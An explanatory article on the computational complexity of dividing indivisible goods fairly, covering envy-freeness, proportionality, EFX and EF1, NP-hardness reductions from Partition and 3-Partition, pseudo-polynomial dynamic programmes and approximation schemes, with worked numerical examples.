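# The computational complexity of fair division with indivisible goods

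## What is being decided, and what makes a problem easy or hard?

Fair division is the study of how to share things among people who value them differently, so that each of them can regard the outcome as fair. Hugo Steinhaus, Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster gave the subject its mathematical form in the 1940s, and for decades most of the theory dealt with resources that can be divided at any point, such as cake or land. Houses, paintings and places on a university course are indivisible, meaning that each must go whole to one person. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) surveys the theory for such goods and mentions three working systems: Course Match, which allocates courses at the Wharton School, and the websites Spliddit and Fair Outcomes, which run fair allocation algorithms for tasks such as sharing rent, splitting taxi fares and dividing a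 set of goods.

A cake always has an envy-free division, one in which nobody prefers another person's piece. Indivisible goods may not have one, because if two people both want a single good, for example, one of them gets nothing and envies the other. Whether a fair division exists depends on the goods and how each person values them, so a computer has to check each case. Computational complexity theory describes how hard that is by classifying problems according to how fast the time to solve them grows with their size.

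### The model

An instance consists of n agents and m goods. Agent i gives each good g a value vᵢ(g), a nonnegative whole number. Valuations are additive, meaning that an agent's value for a bundle (a set of goods) is the sum of her values for the goods in it. Additive valuations can't represent some real preferences, such as valuing a left shoe and a right shoe more together than apart. Requiring whole numbers loses no generality, because an agent with fractional values can multiply them all by a common denominator without changing how she compares bundles.

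An allocation gives every good to exactly one agent, and Aᵢ is agent i's bundle. If goods could be left unallocated, giving out nothing would be envy-free. In *Computing Efficient Envy-Free Partial Allocations of Indivisible Goods*, Bredereck and Luo (2025) start from this observation and look for the weakest extra requirement that makes the problem nontrivial. For example, it is enough to require that each agent receive something she values, and some cases are already hard when agents use just three different values.

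Additivity also keeps the input short. An agent with an additive valuation reports m numbers, one per good, and *Communication Complexity of Discrete Fair Division* (2017) gives this as the reason practical systems such as Spliddit use additive valuations. An agent with an arbitrary valuation would have to report a number for each of the 2ᵐ bundles, which for 50 goods is more than 10¹⁵ numbers. *On Approximately Fair Allocations of Indivisible Goods*, by Lipton, Markakis and colleagues, shows that if an algorithm can only ask agents with such valuations about one bundle at a time, it needs exponentially many questions in the worst case to find an allocation with the least possible envy. With additive valuations, the algorithm has the whole instance from the start as a table of n rows and m columns, so any remaining difficulty is in the computation.

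*Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) stresses that a claim about complexity is meaningful only once we specify how the preferences are written down. Here they are given as a table of whole numbers in binary.

### Four standards of fairness

Amanatidis and colleagues use this instance with three agents and four goods:

| | g1 | g2 | g3 | g4 | all goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent 1 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 30 |
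| agent 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| agent 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

An allocation is envy-free (EF) if no agent values another agent's bundle above her own: vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) for every pair i, j. It is proportional (PROP) if each of the n agents gets at least 1/n of her total value for the goods, which is 10 for every agent in this table.

If agent 1 gets g2 and g3, agent 2 gets g4, and agent 3 gets g1, the allocation is EF. Agent 1 values her own bundle at 12 and the others at 8 and 10, while agents 2 and 3 value every bundle at 10. The allocation is also PROP, as every EF allocation is when valuations are additive. An agent who envies nobody values her bundle at least as much as each of the n bundles, and since these bundles make up all the goods, hers is worth at least 1/n of the total. With two agents, PROP also implies EF, because an agent who has at least half the total value cannot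 prefer the other bundle. This implication can fail with three agents. If agent 1 gets g1, agent 2 gets g2 and g3, and agent 3 gets g4, each agent values her own bundle at 10, so the allocation is PROP, but agent 1 values agent 2's bundle at 12 and envies her.

But her envy would disappear if either good were removed from agent 2's bundle, because she would value the remaining good at only 6, and she values her own bundle at 10. An allocation is envy-free up to any good (EFX) if, whenever one agent envies another, removing any single good from the envied bundle eliminates the envy. Some papers require this only for goods that the envious agent values above zero, which gives a slightly weaker condition.

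Envy-freeness up to one good (EF1) is weaker still, because it only requires that removing some one good from the envied bundle would end the envy. Suppose agent 1 gets g3, agent 2 gets g2 and g4, and agent 3 gets g1. Agent 1 now has 6 and values agent 2's bundle at 14. Without g4 that bundle would be worth 6 to her, so the allocation passes EF1. Without g2 it would still be worth 8, so the allocation fails EFX. Her 6 is also less than her proportional share. Every EF allocation is EFX, and every EFX allocation is EF1. The idea behind EF1 comes from Lipton and colleagues, who proved that there is always an allocation in which no agent's envy exceeds the most that a single good can add to a bundle's value.

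### Existence, search and checking

For each of these standards, we can ask whether an instance has a fair allocation (the existence problem), how to find one if it does (the search problem), and whether a given allocation is fair (the checking problem). These problems can differ greatly in difficulty.

Checking whether an allocation is EF is easy. A computer adds up each agent's values for the goods in each bundle, which takes about nm additions. It then compares each agent's value for her own bundle with her value for each of the others, which takes n(n − 1) comparisons, or six in the table above. PROP needs one comparison per agent. For EF1, the computer first subtracts the value of the envious agent's favourite good in the envied bundle, and for EFX, that of her least favourite. Checking is harder for some other standards, such as the maximin share, where each agent's threshold is itself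 hard to compute.

Existence looks harder, because there are nᵐ allocations. Amanatidis and colleagues give a second instance, with five goods:

| | g1 | g2 | g3 | g4 | g5 | a third of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent 1 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 9⅓ |
| agent 2 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 9⅔ |
| agent 3 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10⅔ |

None of the instance's 243 allocations is PROP, so none is EF. Agent 3 reaches her proportional share only with g1 or with all four other goods. If she takes the four, only one good is left for agents 1 and 2, so one of them gets nothing. If she takes g1, agent 1 needs three goods and agent 2 needs two, but only four remain. The instance still has EFX allocations, including one that gives g4 and g5 to agent 1, g2 and g3 to agent 2, and g1 to agent 3.

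The two instances show an asymmetry that recurs throughout the subject. Given an EF allocation for the first table, a reader can verify it with six comparisons. Proving that the second table has none requires an argument that covers every allocation. That argument was short here, but no known method produces a short one for every such instance.

When solutions are easy to check, finding one is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. An algorithm that always finds an EF allocation when there is one also decides existence, because we can check its output and answer "no" if the check fails. Since EF is easy to check, all the difficulty lies in finding the allocation.

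Where a fair allocation always exists, the only problem is to find one. EF1 allocations always exist, and the round-robin procedure finds one. The agents take turns in a fixed order, each picking her favourite of the remaining goods. An agent never envies anyone who picks after her, since she chooses first in every round. She may envy someone who picks before her, but that envy disappears if we ignore the other agent's first pick, because from then on she chooses before that agent. On the first table, with the agents in numerical order, agent 1 gets g1 and g2, and agent 2, who gets g4, envies her. This allocation is EF1 but not EF, although an EF allocation exists.

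*Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* (2026) reports that with additive valuations, EFX allocations always exist for up to three agents, but that even their existence is an open question for four or more.

### P, NP, coNP and reductions

Complexity theory measures an algorithm by its running time as a function of the input length, the number of symbols needed to write down the instance. *Computers and Intractability* (Garey and Johnson, 1979), the standard textbook, draws the main line between polynomial time, where some fixed power of the input length bounds the running time, and everything slower. Round-robin runs in polynomial time because it has m turns, and on each turn an agent looks through at most m goods. Trying every allocation takes exponential time. With two agents and 50 goods there are about 10¹⁵ allocations, and a computer that checks a billion per second needs 13 days. With 100 goods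 it needs about 40 trillion years.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. EF existence is in NP because an EF allocation is itself such a proof. Lenstra and Rinnooy Kan (1977), in *Computational Complexity of Discrete Optimization Problems*, also describe NP as the problems that a backtracking search of polynomial depth can solve. For EF existence, each level of the search tree decides who gets the next good, so the tree is only m levels deep, and the allocation at the end of each branch can be checked quickly. However, the number of branches grows exponentially with m.

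The counterpart of NP is coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" has a short proof. Deciding whether an instance has no EF allocation is in coNP, because a single EF allocation proves a "no". Some checking problems are also in coNP, such as deciding whether an allocation is Pareto optimal. An allocation is Pareto optimal if no other allocation makes some agent better off and none worse off, so a single allocation that does so proves a "no". Every problem in P is in both NP and coNP.

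Researchers compare the difficulty of two problems using polynomial-time reductions. A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a fast procedure that turns every instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. A fast algorithm for Y would then give a fast algorithm for X, since one could translate any instance of X and solve the result. So if X is hard, Y is hard too. To show that a new problem is hard, one reduces a known hard problem to the new one, not the reverse.

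Knapsack, in the form Lenstra and Rinnooy Kan use, is the problem of deciding whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up exactly to a target b. Partition is the problem of deciding whether a list splits into two groups of equal sum. To turn a Knapsack instance with total A, and b no larger than A, into a Partition instance with the same answer, one adds the numbers 2A − b and A + b to the list. The new total is 4A, so each group in an equal split must sum to 2A. The two new numbers sum to 3A, so they must go in different groups. The group with 2A − b then needs exactly b more from the original numbers. The longer list therefore splits equally exactly when some of the original numbers sum to b. With the numbers 3, 5, 8, 9 and the target 12, one adds 38 and 37. The split {38, 3, 9} and {37, 5, 8}, with 50 on each side, gives the Knapsack solution 3 + 9.

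A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that such problems exist, by reducing every problem in NP to the question of whether a given logical formula can be made true. Since then, a single reduction from any NP-complete problem has been enough to show that another problem is NP-hard. Tens of thousands of problems are now known to be NP-complete, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for all of them, so P would equal NP. The term "NP-complete" applies only to yes-or-no questions, so a search problem is called "NP-hard" instead, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also make P equal to NP.

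Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, though Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report that most computer scientists believe they do. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist who shares that belief, cautions in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity blog, December 2026) that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or differ from NP while existing software copes well with the instances people care about. An NP-completeness result concerns the worst instances, so it gives a strong reason to stop looking for a method that is fast on every input, but a particular family's estate may still be easy to divide.

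### Partition, 3-Partition and the size of numbers

Most of the hardness proofs in fair division with additive valuations begin from one of two problems.

Partition: given positive whole numbers a₁, …, aₘ, is there a way to split them into two groups with equal sums?

The input to 3-Partition is a whole number B and 3q whole numbers that total qB, each strictly between B/4 and B/2. The problem is to decide whether the 3q numbers can be split into q groups that each sum to B.

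The bounds in 3-Partition force every group to be a triple, since any two of the numbers sum to less than B and any four sum to more. For B = 20, the numbers 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7 split into two triples of the form 6 + 7 + 7. The numbers 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 9 have the same total but cannot be split this way, because the 9 would have to be grouped with two numbers that sum to 11, and the two smallest sum to 12.

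Both problems are NP-complete, but they are hard to different degrees because of how computers write numbers. In binary, one million takes 20 digits and each further digit doubles the range, so a short input can contain very large numbers.

Partition can be solved quickly when the numbers are small. The algorithm goes through the list and records every sum that some selection of the numbers so far can reach, dropping any sum above half the total. For 2, 3, 4, 5 the target is 7. The reachable sums are 0 and 2 after the 2, and 0, 2, 3 and 5 after the 3. After the 4 they include 7, so the answer is yes (3 + 4 against 2 + 5). The record never holds more sums than there are whole numbers up to the target T, so the work for m numbers grows roughly as m times T. With 100 numbers of at most 1,000 each, T is at most 50,000 and the algorithm takes a few million steps. If the 100 numbers have fifty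 digits each, the input is only about 17 times longer, but T exceeds 10⁵⁰, which is too large to limit the record in practice, and the number of recorded sums can double with each new number.

An algorithm like this runs in pseudo-polynomial time, meaning its running time is polynomial in the values of the numbers but not in how many digits they have. Partition is weakly NP-hard, which means it is hard only because its numbers may be very large. 3-Partition is strongly NP-hard. It stays NP-complete even if every number in the list is at most a fixed power of q, so a pseudo-polynomial algorithm for it would make P equal to NP. Lenstra and Rinnooy Kan call it the first problem about numerical data shown to be strongly NP-hard.

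The distinction between weak and strong NP-hardness matters in fair division because the numbers in these problems are the agents' values. People who rate goods from 0 to 100 never produce fifty-digit values, so a hardness proof that copies a Partition instance into the agents' values doesn't rule out an algorithm that is fast on their ratings. A reduction from 3-Partition that keeps the numbers small does rule it out, unless P = NP. Hardness for very simple values also rules it out, and Aziz, Li and colleagues (2022) report in *Algorithmic Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items* that deciding whether an envy-free (EF) allocation exists is NP-complete even when every value is 0 or 1.

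### Few agents and identical agents

Two restrictions might make a fair division problem easier. One is to have only two or three agents, with any number of goods. The other is to have identical valuations, where all agents give each good the same value. A milder version allows a few agent types, which are groups of agents who share one valuation. There is some reason to hope that having few agents helps, since Lenstra and Rinnooy Kan observe that the border between easy and hard problems often lies between two and three. For example, deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied is easy with two terms per clause and NP-complete with three. In fair division, the effect depends on the question. According to *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX*, EFX allocations always exist for two agents, and for any number of agents with identical valuations. But deciding whether an EF allocation exists is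 NP-complete even for two agents with identical valuations. *Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2026) studies whether an allocation can be both envy-free and efficient, for every number of agents from two upwards and for several kinds of valuation, and the complexity class changes from one case to the next. The effect of each restriction therefore has to be worked out separately for each standard of fairness, and for existence, search and checking.

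## How hard is it to decide whether a few agents can be made envy-free?

The simplest case is when all agents share a single valuation v, because envy-freeness (EF) and proportionality (PROP) are then equivalent. Let S be the total value of the goods and n the number of agents. In an EF allocation, all bundles have equal value, since otherwise an agent with a less valuable bundle would envy an agent with a more valuable one. Each bundle is therefore worth S/n. In a PROP allocation, every bundle is worth at least S/n, and since the bundle values add up to S, each is worth exactly S/n. Conversely, if all bundles have equal value, nobody envies anybody and everyone has her proportional share.

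### Two identical agents and Partition

Deciding whether goods can be divided between two identical agents without envy is therefore equivalent to the Partition problem. Given a list of whole numbers, we create one good for each number and let both agents value it at that number. The EF allocations are then exactly the splits of the numbers into two groups of equal sum. An algorithm that decides whether an EF allocation exists would thus also solve Partition, so the existence problem is NP-complete, and the same is true for PROP. Lipton and colleagues pointed this out in 2004. The problem is already hard with two agents, the smallest number for which envy is possible.

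Five goods worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 can be divided without envy between two identical agents but not among three. The goods total 30, so two agents need 15 each, which they get if one takes the goods worth 8 and 7 and the other takes the rest. Three agents need 10 each, but whoever gets the good worth 8 would need exactly 2 more, and every other good is worth at least 4.

To extend the hardness result to n identical agents, we add one good worth S/2 for each agent beyond the second. (If S is odd, we first double all the values.) The new total is nS/2, so every bundle must be worth S/2. Each added good fills a bundle by itself. The other two agents must then split the original goods equally, which is possible only if the Partition instance has a solution. Adding a good worth 15 to the example gives three agents an EF allocation, with bundles {15}, {8, 7} and {6, 5, 4}. EF and PROP existence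 are therefore NP-complete for every fixed number of agents n ≥ 2.

### A dynamic programme for a fixed number of agents

The pseudo-polynomial algorithm for Partition extends to any fixed number of agents. It is a dynamic programme, so it processes the goods one at a time and keeps only the information that later steps need. For identical agents, it records the value of each bundle so far, but not which goods are in it.

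1. Start with a record that has one entry, in which all n bundles are worth 0.
2. Take the next good. For each entry in the record, make n new entries by adding the good's value to each bundle in turn.
3. Keep only one copy of entries that coincide, and discard any entry in which a bundle is worth more than S/n.
4. Repeat until no goods are left. If an entry remains, all its bundles are worth exactly S/n, and the answer is yes.

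If the algorithm also stores which earlier entry each new entry came from, it can trace the steps back and output the allocation. For the five goods above, the record develops as follows. The column for two agents lists the possible values of the first agent's bundle, since the second agent gets everything else. The column for three agents lists the bundle values in descending order, because the agents are identical and it doesn't matter who holds which bundle.

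| after the good worth | two agents (limit 15) | three agents (limit 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0, 8 | (8, 0, 0) |
| 7 | 0, 7, 8, 15 | (8, 7, 0) |
| 6 | 6, 7, 8, 13, 14, 15 | (8, 7, 6) |
| 5 | 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 | none |
| 4 | 15 | none |

With three agents, the good worth 5 doesn't fit into any bundle, so the algorithm returns no. With two agents, the value 13 in the fourth row can be reached as 8 + 5 or 7 + 6. The algorithm saves time by keeping 13 only once, since both ways of reaching it leave the same options for the last good.

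The values of n − 1 bundles determine the value of the last, and each value is a whole number no larger than S. The record therefore has at most about Sⁿ⁻¹ entries, and for a fixed n the running time grows roughly as m times Sⁿ⁻¹.

When valuations differ, the algorithm has to track values under each agent's own valuation. *Computing Welfare-Maximizing Fair Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (Aziz, Huang, Mattei and colleagues, 2020) gives a version for each fairness standard. For PROP, an entry holds n numbers, one for each agent's value for her own bundle, and at the end the algorithm looks for an entry in which every agent has at least 1/n of her total value. If no agent's total exceeds V, this takes time of order m times Vⁿ.

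For EF, the algorithm must also track how agents value each other's bundles. For every ordered pair of agents i and j, each table entry stores i's value for her own bundle minus her value for j's. When agent a receives a good, her difference from every other agent rises by her value for the good, and every other agent's difference from a falls by that agent's value for it. If an entry has no negative differences after all goods are assigned, it represents an EF allocation. There are n(n − 1) differences, so the running time is of order m times V to the power n(n − 1). *Fair and Efficient Allocations* describes an equivalent table with n² numbers per entry, one for each agent's value for each bundle.

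The exponent grows quickly with the number of agents. On Spliddit, each user's values add up to 1,000. For two agents, EF and PROP coincide, so each entry needs only two numbers and the record has at most about a million entries, which a laptop can handle. For three agents, the bound is about a billion entries for PROP and more than 10¹⁸ for EF. These are worst-case bounds. With few goods the record is far smaller, since three agents and 12 goods have only 531,441 allocations.

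Aziz, Huang and colleagues compared their dynamic programmes with Gurobi, a general-purpose optimisation program, on 900 artificial instances with two to seven agents. The dynamic programmes were faster with fewer than five agents, but Gurobi overtook them as the instances grew. Only 11.2% of the instances had an EF allocation, while 71.3% had a PROP one. The EF figure is low because each instance had as many goods as agents, and each agent valued the goods at 0, 1, 2 and so on according to a ranking. An agent with no goods would envy someone, so in an EF allocation everyone must get exactly one good, and it must be her favourite. An EF allocation therefore exists only when all the agents have different favourites. This is easy to check, so the experiment compares the speed of the software but does not test it on instances where EF is hard to decide.

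### Why large numbers defeat the algorithm

Like the Partition algorithm that it extends, this one is pseudo-polynomial, because S can be huge even when the input is short. Suppose that two identical agents share 40 goods worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2³⁹. Each value has at most 12 digits. Every selection of the goods has a different sum, so no entries merge, and if the algorithm takes the goods in ascending order, the record has about 550 billion entries by the time one good is left. No envy-free division exists, because only one good has an odd value and so the total is odd, but the algorithm doesn't use that fact.

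Researchers have made the method for two identical agents much faster, though its running time still grows with the size of the values. They usually study Subset Sum, which Lenstra and Rinnooy Kan call Knapsack. Partition is the special case in which the target is half the total. Richard Bellman's original dynamic programme (1957) takes time proportional to the number of goods times the target. Jin and Mao (2026), in *Subset Sum in Almost-Linear Time*, reduce this to roughly the number of goods plus the largest single value. They also explain why there is little room for further improvement. An algorithm whose running time grew only as the 0.99th power of the largest value would refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that, roughly, no method for satisfying logical formulas is much faster than trying every assignment.

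For k identical agents, deciding EF existence means deciding whether the goods' values can be split into k groups with equal sums. *Tight (S)ETH-based Lower Bounds for Pseudopolynomial Algorithms for Bin Packing* (Bringmann, Dürr and Węgrzycki, 2026) proves that, for more than two agents, any algorithm for this problem must either take time exponential in the number of goods or have an exponent that grows in proportion to k. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a weaker version of the same conjecture. The paper leaves open whether the exponent must be exactly k − 1, as in the dynamic programme. The dependence on k is also why the problem becomes hard even when the goods have small values, once the number of agents is not fixed.

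Deciding whether two identical agents can be made envy-free is hard in the worst case, but typical instances are much easier. Jin and Mao recall that if numbers are drawn at random from a range that is not too large compared with how many there are, then with high probability every total is the sum of some subset of them, except totals near zero or near the sum of all the numbers. So if two identical agents have many goods with random values of moderate size, they can almost certainly split them equally whenever the total value is even.

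Second, near-equality is easy to reach if envy is measured as a ratio. Lipton and colleagues considered two measures of how far an allocation is from EF. The first is the largest envy, the difference between an agent's value for someone else's bundle and her value for her own. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an envy within any fixed factor of the minimum, because the minimum may be zero and the algorithm would then have to find an EF allocation. The other measure is the ratio between the two values. For a fixed number of identical agents and any ε > 0, an algorithm can get within a factor 1 + ε of the best possible ratio in time polynomial in the input length and 1/ε. It rounds the values to a coarser scale and runs a dynamic programme on them.

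If we hand out the goods in descending order of value, always to the agent whose bundle is worth the least so far, the ratio is never more than 1.4 times the best possible. In the example, this gives one agent 8, 5 and 4 and the other 7 and 6, so the bundles are worth 17 and 13, a ratio of about 1.31. Equal bundles exist, but this method misses them because it considers only one good at a time. Most families would probably tolerate a small gap when the goods have fifty-digit values, but they may not when the goods are three houses.

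### Agents who almost agree

The difficulty might disappear when the agents have different tastes, since each can then take what she likes best. A 2014 result by Dickerson and colleagues, cited in *Efficient Fair Division with Minimal Sharing* (Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi, 2020), supports this for random values. If there are many goods, giving each one to the agent who values it most is envy-free with high probability.

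Segal-Halevi (2019), in *Fair Division with Bounded Sharing*, proves that deciding whether an envy-free allocation exists stays NP-complete for every fixed number of agents, even when no two agents have the same ratio of values for any two goods. The same holds for proportional allocations. The proof for two agents, Alice and Bob, starts from a Partition instance whose numbers sum to 2T. Alice values each good at its number, and Bob values each good slightly more, with the extra amounts adding up to 1/2.

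Suppose there is an equal split. Bob takes whichever half he prefers and Alice takes the other, and since both halves are worth T to her, neither envies the other. Conversely, suppose there is an EF allocation. Alice has at least T. If she had more, she would have at least T + 1, because her values are whole numbers. Bob's bundle would then be worth at most T − 1 to her and, since the extra amounts in his values are so small, at most T − 1/2 to him. That is less than half of his total, so he would envy her. Alice therefore has exactly T and the allocation is an equal split, so the question is still Partition.

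For more agents, he adds one good for each additional agent, who values it at almost her entire total. She has to receive it, because everything else together is worth less than her proportional share. That leaves the original goods for Alice and Bob.

The following instance is the earlier example with all values multiplied by ten, so that Bob's small extra amounts become whole numbers.

| | g1 | g2 | g3 | g4 | g5 | all goods |
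|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 300 |
| Bob | 80 | 72 | 61 | 51 | 41 | 305 |
| Alice's value ÷ Bob's | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.984 | 0.980 | 0.976 | |

To avoid envy, Alice needs a bundle worth at least 150 to her, and Bob needs one worth at least 152.5 to him. The only envy-free allocation gives Alice g1 and g2, which are worth 150 to her, and gives Bob the other three goods, which are worth 153 to him. If they swapped bundles, Bob would have 152 and would envy Alice.

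### Requiring fractional Pareto optimality

The complexity changes if we also require a strong form of efficiency called fractional Pareto optimality (fPO). An allocation that gives each good whole to a single agent is fPO if it is Pareto optimal even when compared with allocations that split goods between agents.

The EF allocation in the table fails it. Suppose Alice gives Bob half of g2 and receives 59% of g3 in return. She gives up 35 and gains 35.4, while Bob gives up 35.99 and gains 36, so both are better off. The trade works because g2 is worth about 0.972 times as much to Alice as to Bob, while g3 is worth about 0.984 times as much. Whenever Alice holds a good with a lower ratio than some good that Bob holds, they can make a trade like this.

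If all the ratios differ and we sort the goods from highest ratio to lowest, an fPO allocation therefore gives Alice every good before some cut and Bob every good after it. With two agents, every such cut also gives an fPO allocation. There are only m + 1 places to cut, and Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi use this to decide in O(m log m) time, most of it spent sorting, whether two agents have an allocation that is both EF and fPO.

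In the example, the order is g1, g3, g4, g5, g2. If Alice takes g1 and g3, she has 140, less than the 150 she needs. If she also takes g4, Bob has 113, less than the 152.5 he needs. Every other cut is worse for one of them, so no allocation is both EF and fPO. If Bob's values were instead 81, 71, 61, 51 and 41, the order would be g1, g2, g3, g4, g5. Cutting after g2 would then give Alice 150 and Bob 153, which is EF.

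The fast algorithm solves a narrower problem than the one we started with. In the table it returns no although an EF allocation exists, and finding an EF allocation in general is still as hard as Partition. Also requiring ordinary Pareto optimality would not make the problem easier for two agents. *Fair and Efficient Allocations* explains that two agents are envy-free exactly when each has at least half of her total value, and that an improvement that makes neither of them worse off preserves this. So an EF allocation exists exactly when there is one that is both EF and Pareto optimal.

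The efficiency requirement also rules out nothing when two agents have identical positive valuations. Any gain for one is then a loss for the other, so every allocation is fPO and the problem is again Partition. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi remark that papers often describe a problem as hard "even" for identical valuations, whereas for their problem identical valuations are the hard case.

Between the two extremes, the difficulty depends on how many goods have the same ratio. If k goods are tied at the cut, there are 2ᵏ ways to divide them between Alice and Bob, and each may give a different result. For any fixed number of agents, the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the largest group of tied goods grows no faster than the logarithm of m. It is NP-hard if that group grows like some fixed power of m, such as the square root. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi leave open the complexity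 for growth rates in between.

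## What changes when the number of agents is not fixed?

The dynamic programme for identical agents has the number of agents n in the exponent of its running time, so it is of little use when n grows with the number of goods, as it usually does when a university allocates course places to students. When n grows this way, deciding whether an envy-free (EF) allocation exists is NP-complete even if no good has a large value.

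### From 3-Partition to envy-freeness

The proof for identical agents reduces from 3-Partition, the problem of splitting 3q numbers, each strictly between B/4 and B/2, into q triples that each sum to B. Segal-Halevi describes the reduction in later work with Samuel Bismuth and Ivan Bliznets. It creates one good for each number and q agents who all value each good at its number.

Suppose the numbers split into q triples that each sum to B. If each agent gets one triple, every bundle is worth B to every agent, so no agent envies another.

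Conversely, in an EF allocation the identical agents have bundles of equal value, so each bundle is worth exactly B. Given the bounds on the numbers, each bundle must then contain exactly three goods, so the bundles solve the 3-Partition instance. An EF allocation therefore exists exactly when the instance has a solution. The same is true of a proportional (PROP) allocation, since EF and PROP are equivalent for identical agents.

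For example, when q = 2 and B = 20, the goods could be worth 6, 7, 7, 6, 6 and 8. The agent who gets the good worth 8 needs two more goods worth 12 in total, which must be two of the goods worth 6. The other agent gets 6, 7 and 7, which also sum to 20, so the allocation is EF. When B = 20, each good must be worth 6, 7, 8 or 9, and only four lists of six such values sum to 40. Three of them can be split equally. The fourth is 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 9, and its most even split is 21 to 19.

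With two agents and such small values, a person can solve the problem by hand, but it becomes hard as q grows. With ten agents and B = 100, there are 30 goods worth between 26 and 49 each, and about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ ways to form ten triples. Good software can skip most of them, but no known algorithm is guaranteed to finish in time polynomial in the number of agents. The goods here have two-digit values, while those in the hard instances for two agents have enormous values.

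### What strong hardness rules out

3-Partition is strongly NP-complete and the reduction copies its numbers unchanged, so EF existence for identical agents is strongly NP-complete too.

When the number of agents is part of the input, deciding whether an envy-free (EF) allocation exists stays NP-hard even if the values are written in unary, with 40 strokes for a good worth 40 instead of six binary digits. For two agents, the dynamic programme runs in time polynomial in the unary length, though that length is enormous for fifty-digit values. The hard 3-Partition instances become only polynomially longer in unary, so a pseudo-polynomial algorithm for EF existence would imply P = NP.

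A weaker goal is an algorithm whose running time is some function of n times a power of the input length that does not depend on n. In *Envy-free Allocations with Individual Payments*, Bredereck, Deltl and colleagues (2026) study a model in which agents can pay each other up to individual budgets. If all the budgets are zero, the problem is to decide whether an ordinary EF allocation exists. They show that this case is W[1]-hard in the number of agents, even when the agents are identical and the values are written in unary. W[1]-hardness is strong evidence that no algorithm with such a running time exists, much as NP-hardness is strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

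Such an algorithm does exist if the multiplier may also depend on the largest value any agent gives to a single good. Two goods are of the same kind if every agent values them equally. If no value exceeds k, there are at most (k + 1)ⁿ kinds, and whether an allocation is EF depends only on how many goods of each kind each agent gets. These counts are whole-number unknowns in a set of linear inequalities, one for each pair of agents. Hendrik Lenstra published a method in 1983 that solves such systems in polynomial time when the number of unknowns is fixed.

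When the agents are identical, limiting the number of different values the goods can have is enough for a polynomial-time algorithm, however many agents there are. The algorithm gives out bundles one at a time, each worth exactly 1/n of the total, and records which collections of goods could be left. If the m goods come in λ kinds, there are at most (1 + m/λ)^λ such collections, which is polynomial in m for a fixed λ. Bredereck and colleagues prove a similar bound, with an exponent of 2λ, for their more general model.

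If identical agents rate their goods from 0 to 100, the problem is formally in P. But the exponent in the running-time bound is about 200, so the algorithm would be useless in practice. The result does not cover the hard instances of 3-Partition, because their values, although small, grow with the number of agents.

### How close to equal one can get

If equal bundles are hard to find, one can look for bundles that are as equal as possible. Three natural objectives are to maximise the value of the least valuable bundle, to minimise the value of the most valuable one, and to minimise the ratio of the largest bundle value to the smallest, which is the envy ratio for identical agents. All three are old scheduling problems, in which the agents are machines, the goods are jobs and the values are running times. Aziz, Rauchecker and colleagues (2016) use this connection in *Approximation Algorithms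 for Max-Min Share Allocations of Indivisible Chores and Goods* and note that the first two problems are strongly NP-hard.

For a fixed number of identical agents, a fully polynomial approximation scheme gets within a factor 1 + ε of the best envy ratio, in time polynomial in both the input length and 1/ε. When the number of agents is not fixed, no such scheme exists unless P = NP, because it could solve 3-Partition.

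To see why, suppose that a 3-Partition instance has no solution. All values are whole numbers and the average bundle is worth B, so some bundle is worth at least B + 1 and another at most B − 1. The envy ratio is therefore at least (B + 1)/(B − 1), which is more than 1 + 2/B. If the instance does have a solution, the best ratio is 1, and a scheme with ε = 1/B must return an allocation with a ratio of at most 1 + 1/B. The only possible ratio in that range is 1, so the scheme would find the solution. Its running time would be polynomial in B, which is small in the hard instances.

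For B = 20, a ratio below 21/19 (about 1.105) is possible only if the bundles are equal. The lowest ratio for the list 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 9 is exactly 21/19.

The argument doesn't rule out a scheme that runs in polynomial time for each fixed ε but slows down sharply as ε shrinks. Lipton and colleagues found such a scheme for any number of identical agents. Let L be the average value per agent. Giving a good worth L or more to an agent who gets nothing else doesn't worsen the best achievable ratio. For the remaining goods, some optimal allocation gives every agent a bundle worth between L/2 and 2L.

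The algorithm then rounds the values of the larger goods up to a coarse grid and replaces the smallest goods with equal pieces of about the same total value. Only a fixed number of different values remain, so only a fixed number of different bundles are worth between L/2 and 2L. The algorithm uses Lenstra's method to decide how many agents get each type of bundle, which takes polynomial time because the number of unknowns depends only on ε. It then converts the solution back into one for the original goods. Rounding worsens the result by at most a factor of 1 + ε.

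This result is mainly theoretical. For ε = 0.1, the grid in the proof allows 313,041 values, and the number of bundles that can be made from them is far larger. Handing out goods in descending order of value, a rule Ronald Graham proposed for scheduling, keeps its factor of 1.4 for any number of identical agents and needs little more than sorting.

The scheme works only for identical valuations, and in 2004 Lipton and colleagues left open the envy-ratio problem for agents with different valuations. *An Additive Approximation Scheme for the Nash Social Welfare Maximization* (2022) also covers identical agents, but its objective is the geometric mean of their values. If an EF allocation exists, it maximises this mean, because the total value is fixed and the mean is largest when all bundles have equal value. The paper's scheme finds an allocation whose mean falls short of the maximum by at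 most ε times the value of the most valuable good.

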